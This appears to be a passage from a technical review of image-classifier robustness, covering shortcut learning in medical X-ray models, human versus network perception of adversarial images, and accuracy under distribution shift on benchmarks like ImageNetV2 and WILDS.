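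A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Technicians place a metal token in the picture to mark left or right, and its style varies between hospitals, but the network did not need it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

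The researchers then varied the link between hospital and disease. Each row of the table describes a separate set of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
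| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Unequal pneumonia rates across the training hospitals raised the network's scores on images from those hospitals and apparently lowered its scores on outside images from Indiana. The drop is less certain than the rise because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and each of its scores could be off by about 0.09 in either direction.

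The same problem can occur in a model built for one hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department in all 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

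### COVID-19 models and the source of the X-ray

In 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, often taking all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the film, then predicts the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested what networks learn from such data. They had to rebuild the published models because, as DeGrave told Physics World, researchers usually release instructions for building a model instead of the trained model. The audit therefore provides strong evidence about the training methods but only indirect evidence about any one published system.

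Their first dataset followed the usual approach, combining 408 positive images from publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their second should have been safer, since both its positive and negative images came from Spain's Valencia region. Networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance when tested on the second. Networks trained on the Valencia images also did well on images from that dataset and poorly on the first. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap also remained when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it, so mismatched labels are an unlikely explanation.

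To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the network's output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control, none lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

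DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The audited classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite label.

At least one model of this kind, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", according to the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington.

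### Traces of treatment

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show patients who have already been treated. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set for drains and found them in 80% of cases. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

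The network therefore performed worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who most needed a diagnosis because the condition can kill. Testing at another hospital might well not reveal this fault, because doctors everywhere use chest drains.

The difference in AUC does not by itself prove that the network relied on drains, because lungs that needed a drain may also have collapsed further, which would make them easier to recognise. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. In two collections of chest X-rays, models predicted pneumothorax with higher confidence when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the condition. Erasing the drain from the same images would be a more direct test.

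Ink on the skin can similarly affect models that detect melanoma. Surgeons draw on the skin around a mole before removing it, and they may be more likely to outline a suspicious one. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites an earlier study in which a model rated several benign moles as more suspicious when they had markings next to them. Its specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly identified as benign, dropped significantly. The researchers citing this result kept marked images in their own data, reasoning that the risk was smaller because every lesion they studied needed surgery.

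### Searching for cues that nobody suspects

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, looked for shortcuts without choosing a cue in advance. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals. In their best-known case, a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of everyday photographs, recognised horse photographs by a copyright tag in the corner. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which repeats the analysis, describes the model as a Fisher vector classifier. This technique is older than deep networks, so shortcut learning doesn't require a deep network.

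The search used spectral relevance analysis, which Delzer and Bender later found unreliable for watermarks and gender. The method groups saliency maps for a person to inspect. Grouping makes a repeated pattern, such as the same bright corner in the maps of many horse pictures, harder to dismiss than a single odd map.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, used language models instead of a person for the first inspection and measured how often the search worked. They trained sound classifiers on recordings in which, for example, applause always came with laughter. Their program cut out the moments that most affected each answer, had several models describe them, and collected the descriptions that recurred. The classifiers learned four of the five planted cues, and the program identified three of those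 four. It described the other, wind behind birdsong, only as a "continuous sound". Shortcuts in real datasets may be harder to find, since these cues were present in every training clip of the target class.

### How each method can mislead

Auditors can test a model at another site without guessing which cue it relies on, but a fall in performance there can have many causes. In Beery and colleagues' camera-trap study, for example, unfamiliar scenery could not explain the whole fall. Hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are and how readily they label an image as diseased. Zech and colleagues point out that a model can even score higher at a new hospital if the labels there are more accurate.

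Good performance at a new site can also mislead if the shortcut works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at other hospitals. Either could help predict COVID-19 at both sites if it correlated with the diagnosis, for example if more men than women had tested positive. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

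Saliency maps are the easiest of these methods to over-read. The version that DeGrave and colleagues used, called Expected Gradients, compares the image x with many reference images x′. The importance of pixel i is

average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, measured at x′ + α(x − x′)

where f is the network's output and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The program blends the reference image into the real one and averages the pixel's effect along the way. If a pixel has the same value in the image and in every reference, its importance is zero, however strongly the network would react to a change in it. The map therefore depends in principle on the references, although DeGrave and colleagues got similar maps when they took the references from another dataset.

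The larger problem is that a map shows where a cue is but not what it is. If the lungs light up, the network may be detecting disease or responding to the sharpness of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast differed between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, a widely used COVID-19 dataset. Such differences are present throughout an image, including the lungs, so a network that relied on them could produce a reassuring map. A model may also appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, Janizek told the Allen School, and problems become clear only over many images. Zech and colleagues called heatmaps "inexact" and drew their main conclusions from other tests.

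Editing the suspected cue gives the best evidence that a network uses it, because the rest of the image stays the same. But someone has to suspect the cue first, and the edit itself may disturb the network, which is why the marker experiment needed random patches as a control. The measured effect also applies only to the edited images. The millionfold change in the odds came from one image and doesn't show how many diagnoses the markers changed. With generative networks, no one has to pick a cue, but the networks change several at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

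Splitting the results by subgroup shows who is affected, but only if the right subgroups were recorded. In another test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The 90.0% figure is based on 38 images, of which the model missed about four. The groups that matter can also change. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where new variants and vaccination created patient groups that no early dataset could have recorded.

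Programs can search for unrecorded subgroups by clustering images by the network's internal features. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the pneumothorax images. Drains appeared in 17% of images in a cluster with many errors and in 84% of images in a cluster with few. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method did not separate the already known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) offers a reason to expect such misses: training encourages networks to discard variations irrelevant to the task, so the clusters may not reflect them. This objection applies less to shortcuts, since a network can't rely on a cue it has discarded.

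### Medical models with larger pretraining

The networks in the older audits were pretrained on ImageNet, if at all. Newer medical models are pretrained on much larger collections, often of images paired with text. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) audited both general-purpose models of this kind and ones adapted to medicine, such as MedGemma. Accuracy collapsed on particular findings, but the average hid this. The labels in public X-ray collections often come from written reports and can be wrong, so the researchers repeated the main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

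The audit also compared demographic groups, matched so that each had the same mix of findings and labels. Otherwise one group could score lower only because its members had conditions that are harder to see.

Larger pretraining has therefore not removed the hidden failures that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described. Whether it has reduced reliance on shortcuts is a separate question, because a model can miss a finding without relying on a misleading cue. Answering it would require testing models with different amounts of pretraining on the same X-rays, with and without the drain or marker. There is some reason to doubt that it has, since *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcuts are not confined to COVID-19 or to particular architectures, and that adding data does not necessarily help.

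### How common shortcuts are

These audits show that models trained on real medical data can learn shortcuts, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Auditors tend to choose models they already distrust, as DeGrave and colleagues did, and an audit that finds nothing wrong is probably less likely to be published. The pneumonia, COVID-19 and pneumothorax studies also all used the same NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays, so they are not independent samples of medical data.

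The search for sharpness and contrast cues is more informative because it also reported negative results. It found the cues in COVIDx but not in three other COVID-19 collections, which medical professionals had curated. One of the three was the source of the positive images from Valencia. This doesn't contradict DeGrave and colleagues, because they combined those images with COVID-negative images from a separate collection, and the differences they found were in markers and positioning.

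Models also don't always use the cues in their training data. The clearest evidence comes from language models, which learn shortcuts too. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It detects models that answer yes whenever the two sentences share the same words, as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" do. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) edited suspected cues out of sentences while keeping their meaning. Of ten cues linked to the labels in the training data, the models BERT and RoBERTa relied on nine and six respectively. On a different task, judging whether a review is positive, the same procedure found no cue that the models relied on. Counting suspicious correlations in datasets would therefore overstate the number of shortcuts that models learn. A count of published failures would also mislead,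 because it leaves out both the models that passed and the ones nobody checked.

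## Human observers and networks on the same images

Comparing a model's answers with people's answers to the same images, and not only with the correct labels, can help show whether the model's failures reflect a difference in kind between human and network vision. If a perturbation that changes a network's answer from "cat" to "dog" has no effect on people, the network and people probably rely on different information. If it makes people slightly more likely to answer "dog", both may use some of the same information but weight it differently.

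### Guessing a network's label

Nguyen and colleagues described some of their fooling images as unrecognisable to human eyes. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this by asking people to guess which label a machine had given to each image. In the first of eight experiments, people saw 48 of the patterned images and chose AlexNet's label over one taken at random from another image 74% of the time. In a later experiment, the researchers offered people all 48 labels and asked "What is this?" Their answers matched AlexNet's about as often as those of another group who had tried to guess its label.

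Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with it on average.

| Images and possible answers | People who agreed more often than chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
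| Patterned images; network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned images; network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned images; 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static-like images; one of eight to match a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits; nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a perturbed corner; two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
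| Computer-generated 3D objects; two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The percentages of people who agreed with AlexNet overstate how strong the agreement was. With 48 labels, anyone who matched AlexNet on at least two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it on one. By that method, about 45% of people guessing at random would have counted. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched AlexNet on half of the images. Agreement also varied by image. It was at or below chance for 21 of the images but high for one that AlexNet labeled "chainlink fence" and that resembles a chainlink fence.

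Dujmović and colleagues then tested how much the choice of labels matters. They showed people ten of the images, each with the network's label and three others. When the other labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other labels shared visible features with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network labelled an orange curve "volcano", and the other labels sharing its features were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

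Much of the original agreement therefore probably came from ruling out labels that obviously did not fit. The researchers picked the tempting labels by eye, so the 28.5% comes from a deliberately hard test and the 49.8% from an easy one. Even so, people could hardly pick the network's label out of four, though the network had given it a probability above 99% with all 1,000 labels available.

Agreement between people and networks disappeared for static-like images that Dujmović and colleagues made by following a network's gradient. They also collected images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks chosen at random agreed on these more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the wrong labels were plausible. The networks evidently share a way of responding to these images that people lack.

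### Perturbations that sway people slightly

Perturbed photographs are a different test, because they still show a recognisable object. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed perturbations that were likely to fool people too. They computed each perturbation against ten networks together, after giving each network a first layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 brightness levels, which is visible but seldom changes the answer of someone with time to look.

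Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of noise masks, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its size and general appearance but broke its alignment with the object. People made more errors with the original perturbation than with the control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment and puts the average increase at 4 to 9 percentage points.

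The perturbation might have caused errors by hiding useful details, so Elsayed and colleagues ran another test in which neither answer was correct. For example, they might perturb a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog", with a budget of 40 levels, and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the target class more than half the time, which a general loss of detail can't explain. Hidden details may still account for some of the errors in the main experiment. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit for cat and dog images, the error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control.

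In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used perturbation budgets of 2 to 16 levels and showed people two versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit. In the strictest experiment, one version was perturbed towards, for example, "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the photograph showed neither. People had to say which version looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Someone who always chose the sharper or cleaner picture could not answer both questions correctly.

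Across all budgets, the 389 participants chose the version the networks favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With a budget of only 2 levels, they chose it 52% of the time. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

The effect is reliable but very small, and the task was designed to bring it out by showing two pictures of the same object. When people labelled single pictures, they made few errors even at 16 levels. These results fit Ilyas and colleagues' finding that perturbations contain patterns common in real photographs. People seem slightly sensitive to some of those patterns, but they hardly use them when the object is visible.

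In a direct comparison, people thought perturbations from a transformer looked more like the target class than those from a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely.

### Perturbations from robust networks

Much larger effects appear when the perturbations come from adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three trained adversarially at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They used PGD on each network to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal. People saw each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds, then had unlimited time to choose one of the nine categories.

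The main comparison changed images by an ℓ2 norm of at most 30. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this maximum equals a typical change of about 20 levels per pixel value. It is ten times the limit used to train the middle robust network, but well below the distance of about 130 between two typical ImageNet photographs. Random changes of this size do not affect people's answers.

Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people either. Perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 changed people's answers so that about 90% no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, had no such effect.

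An attack changes the patterns that the attacked network is most sensitive to. For an ordinary network, these include non-robust features, which people barely notice. A robust network relies less on those features, so PGD must alter patterns that are harder to disturb. Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that people use many of these patterns too. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because random changes of the same size have no effect on people.

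The match is incomplete, because perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as those of a second, separately trained robust network. More adversarial training did not always improve the match. Perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 10 disrupted people's answers less than those from the network trained at 3. Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that human vision becomes robust through anything like adversarial training.

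Calling these pictures adversarial examples is also questionable. If most people see a bird in an altered picture of a dog, a network that labels it "bird" is not clearly wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues attributed the plateau they predicted in robust accuracy partly to such images.

### Whether people and networks miss the same images

Two observers can be equally accurate but fail on different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure how far their errors coincide. Suppose observers i and j label fractions pᵢ and pⱼ of the images correctly. If their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a fraction

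c_exp = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

If c_obs is the fraction on which this actually happens, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means that the two observers' errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and 1 means that both observers miss exactly the same images. A negative value means less overlap than chance.

Suppose a person labels 80 of 100 images correctly and a network labels 70 correctly. By chance, both would be right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the images. If both are right on 60 images and both are wrong on 10, the observed rate is 70%, so κ = (0.70 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.21. Even if the network missed every image that the person missed, κ would reach only 0.74, because the network makes ten more errors.

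Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks on the pictures from the earlier texture experiments. On the conflict pictures, error agreement (κ) averaged 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person, and 0.080 between AlexNet and a person. ResNet-50's errors were therefore no more like people's than those of AlexNet, the older network. The networks' errors matched one another more closely than people's errors did on conflict pictures, line drawings and silhouettes.

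Differences in accuracy explain part of the gap on conflict pictures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports that people label about 78% of these pictures correctly and convolutional networks about 20%, if the shape's class counts as correct. At those accuracies, the upper-limit formula in *Beyond accuracy* gives a maximum κ of 0.13, so ResNet-50's 0.068 is about half the maximum. The low score therefore partly reflects these networks' known preference for texture. Consistency with people was also close to zero on line drawings, which have no competing texture, though networks are much less accurate than people on those too.

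In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), models trained on large datasets matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of 17 sets of altered images. Their errors also became more like people's, and on sketches κ nearly reached the human level. But the gap in κ remained large on 12 of the 17 sets, and the more robust models did no better. The models and people agreed more often largely because both were usually right.

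*LAION-C* (2025) applies the same measure to models trained on huge collections of web images, using new distortions that are less like their training data. Scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C had levelled off, while scores on the new images still varied widely between models. Harder images are useful because κ is not very informative when either observer makes almost no errors. The 2021 results come from much older models, so they are weak evidence about how closely the errors of 2026 models match people's.

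### What makes a comparison fair

Attackers can compute a network's gradient but not a brain's, so people in these experiments see only perturbations made for networks. Stronger perturbations made for human vision might exist. Gaziv et al. and Veerabadran et al. made their comparisons fairer by also testing networks that were not used to make the perturbations, but those networks still resembled the attacked ones far more than a brain does.

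Viewing time matters because people with more time can use the visual cortex's many feedback connections, which most of these networks lack. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that their perturbations seldom fooled people with unlimited time either because feedback may protect people or because people may be vulnerable only to other perturbations, which researchers can't find using single-pass networks. Gaziv and colleagues found that their perturbations worked about equally well at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. They showed no mask after the picture, so feedback could continue once it disappeared, but this did not prevent the effect.

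Adding feedback to a network does not necessarily make its errors more human. Geirhos and colleagues tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network that its designers modelled on the primate visual system. Its κ with people on the conflict pictures was 0.066, but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which recurrent connections made networks more robust to attack, though that is a separate question from whether their errors resemble people's.

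The answer format can favour either people or networks. An ImageNet classifier has to choose one of 1,000 labels, even for an image that shows none of them. Zhou and Firestone point out that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, while a classifier has no way to express the difference. Forcing people to choose a label removes this advantage, but a short list of labels also gives them hints. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily identify the target classes without such a list.

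They also argue that people may miss faint perturbations because of limits in their eyes rather than in how they recognise objects. Some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on an ordinary screen. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, and people can see those changes clearly. In addition, one method produced some fooling images that people could match to the label and some that they could not.

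Treating people's answers as the standard is open to question. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether predictive patterns that people can't see are real properties of objects or artefacts of the method, like lens flares in photographs. Artefacts can also be useful for prediction, so high accuracy on new photographs does not show which they are.

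People and networks also learn from very different experience. Veerabadran and colleagues note that people see a moving, three-dimensional world and use vision for many purposes, while most of these networks learn only to label still photographs. Early experience can have lasting effects on people. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that children born with cataracts can still have trouble recognising how parts are arranged after surgery. Comparing a trained network with an adult therefore can't show whether their errors differ because of how they process images or because of what they have seen. Lu and colleagues took a step towards separating the two by training networks on images adjusted to match an infant's eyesight, but they adjusted only sharpness, contrast and colour.

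## New test sets and comparisons across many models

In a 2019 *Distill* reply to Ilyas and colleagues, two researchers argued that the study of adversarial examples had become too narrow. In their view, networks fail on unfamiliar data because they rely on superficial patterns that predict the label only in data like the training set. On this account, an attacker who searches for the most harmful perturbation is looking for the worst case of distribution shift. As an example of superficial patterns, they described networks trained and tested on ImageNet images filtered to keep only the finest detail. The networks labelled half of the images correctly, although the filtered images look plain grey to a person.

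If small perturbations are only one kind of shift, defending against them may not help with the others. Adversarial training had lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. The two critics therefore wanted harder and more varied test sets. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that robustness should cover far more than norm-bounded changes, and added that finding other predictive patterns people can't see would support their own case.

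### What each test set changes

Most of the new test sets use ImageNet's classes, so researchers can test an ImageNet classifier on them without retraining it. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a distribution shift synthetic if it comes from altering existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified.

| Test set | Images | Main difference from the ordinary test |
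|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other damage, at five levels of severity | Picture quality |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by following ImageNet's original procedure | Small, unplanned differences in collection |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects in many settings, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's | Pose and background |
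| ImageNet-A | Web photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabelled, in 200 classes | Difficulty for that network |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions, in 200 classes | Style and medium |
| WILDS | Several collections from practical uses, such as satellite and medical images | Place, time or equipment |

ImageNet-C changes only image quality, so the cause of a drop in accuracy is clear. The cause is harder to identify for ImageNetV2, because its collectors tried not to change anything. People are about equally accurate on ImageNetV2 and the original test set, so the new photographs are probably not just harder to recognise. ObjectNet has some questionable labels, but accuracy still drops substantially after allowing for them.

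Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) describe three of the WILDS collections in *Accuracy on the Line*. In iWildCam, the classifier names the animal in camera-trap photographs from sites absent from the training set, the problem that Beery and colleagues had studied. In FMoW, the training images are satellite pictures from 2002 to 2013, the test images date from 2016 to 2018, and the score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the classifier is least accurate. In Camelyon17, the classifier detects tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that supplied no training images and that stains and scans its samples differently.

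The first scores on ImageNet-A need careful interpretation because the collectors kept only pictures that one ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. On test sets without this filtering, the first drops in accuracy were smaller, but later networks closed the gap more slowly. A very low score on filtered images may therefore be due more to the filter than to the difficulty of the shift.

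Averaged over 38 kinds of synthetic change to the images, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 21.6% and a ResNet-50's from 76.1% to 41.6%, a loss of about 35 points each. The accuracy of one of the best networks, an EfficientNet trained partly on adversarial images, fell only from 85.4% to 71.9%. On ImageNetV2, the most accurate network in the study still lost 7.5 points.

### Accuracy beyond what the ordinary score predicts

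A network that is more accurate on ordinary images is usually also more accurate on shifted ones, which makes it hard to tell whether a new method has improved robustness or only accuracy. Suppose one network scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second does better on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

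Taori and colleagues compare each network's shifted accuracy with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. They call the difference effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the network's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and the function β gives the expected shifted accuracy. β comes from a straight line fitted to the accuracies of networks trained only on ImageNet without any robustness method, after converting each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)). The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for about 18 times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.

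The most accurate network in the study, an EfficientNet-L2 that was also trained on 300 million images outside ImageNet, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. At that level, the line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%. Its accuracy was actually 80.8%, a drop of 7.5 points, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points, compared with the 8.6 needed to close the gap completely.

A gain of about one point is within the normal variation among ordinary networks. GoogLeNet, which had no special training, was 1.0 point above the line, and a small EfficientNet was 0.8 points below it. A pattern across related networks is better evidence than any single value. For example, four networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images were all 1.3 to 1.6 points above the line.

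Effective robustness can also rise while a network becomes less accurate. A ResNet-50 trained on blurred images was 1.3 points above the line, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 31.9%. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in a network's accuracy on shifted data when a method is applied to it. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

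### Little carry-over from synthetic to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Many methods protected networks well against synthetic changes to images but hardly helped on ImageNetV2. Versions of ResNet-50 showed this pattern.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on synthetically altered images | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
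| Ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| With Stylized-ImageNet added | 74.6% | 47.9% | 0.6 |
| With Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 45.6% | 0.2 |
| With two methods of distorting training images, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | 62.4% | 32.4% | 0.5 |
| With a large set of extra web images | 81.2% | 54.0% | 1.4 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised a network's accuracy on altered images by almost 17 points, but its accuracy on ImageNetV2 was still about what one would expect from its accuracy on the original ImageNet test set. Among networks with some special training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to PGD attacks.

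Adversarial training did carry over to one natural shift. Shankar and colleagues collected short runs of video frames that look alike to people, and counted a run as correct only if a network labelled every frame correctly. On one of the two video sets, adversarially trained networks scored on average 6.7 points above the accuracy predicted from their standard test accuracy. This is not surprising, because the test resembles an attack in taking the worst of several nearly identical images. But these networks also started from lower standard accuracy. For ResNet-50, the average relative robustness was −8.5 points, meaning that the adversarially trained networks labelled fewer runs correctly than an ordinary one.

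Results on ImageNet-R were different. One adversarially trained network lay 22.7 points above the line, and its accuracy on the renditions was 5.7 points higher than without that training. DeepAugment combined with AugMix reached 11.2 points above the line, although DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Some networks trained on huge web collections did best, at up to 29.1 points above the line, but those collections may contain paintings and drawings.

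Extra training data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the line on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues also trained models on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet. Using fewer images or fewer classes lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. More images of the same kind therefore don't seem to be enough to improve effective robustness, although the experiment did not test datasets larger than ImageNet.

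### A straight line through thousands of models

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks and older methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, to see how widely such lines occur. They plotted Φ⁻¹ of the shifted accuracy against Φ⁻¹ of the ordinary accuracy. Φ⁻¹ is the function from the formula for errors in noise, and it stretches the scale in much the same way as the logarithm above. R² is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for.

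| Training images | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with added fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW satellite pictures | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New sites | 0.881 | 66 |
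| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New sites | 0.536 | 63 |

Except for the camera traps, ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy almost exactly, though models score lower on the shifted test. Earlier theory had not predicted this pattern. It bounded the difference between the two accuracies using a measure of the distance between the distributions, so its predictions were precise only when the accuracies were nearly the same.

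CIFAR-10 models stayed on the same line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy when they were trained for longer, made larger or smaller, or trained on only 1% of the images. These changes only moved them along it. Logistic regression lay on the same line as modern networks. On these shifts, the changes that improved image classifiers over the years had raised both kinds of accuracy.

Miller and colleagues also constructed a simple mathematical model that produces a line. Each of two classes has a Gaussian distribution with the same spread σ in every direction, and the classes' centres lie on opposite sides of the origin. The shift multiplies the centres' distance from the origin by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and then moves the two centres a distance β in opposite directions along a randomly chosen line. For a linear classifier in many dimensions,

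Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

If α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy has about 82% shifted accuracy, and one with 99% ordinary accuracy has about 95%.

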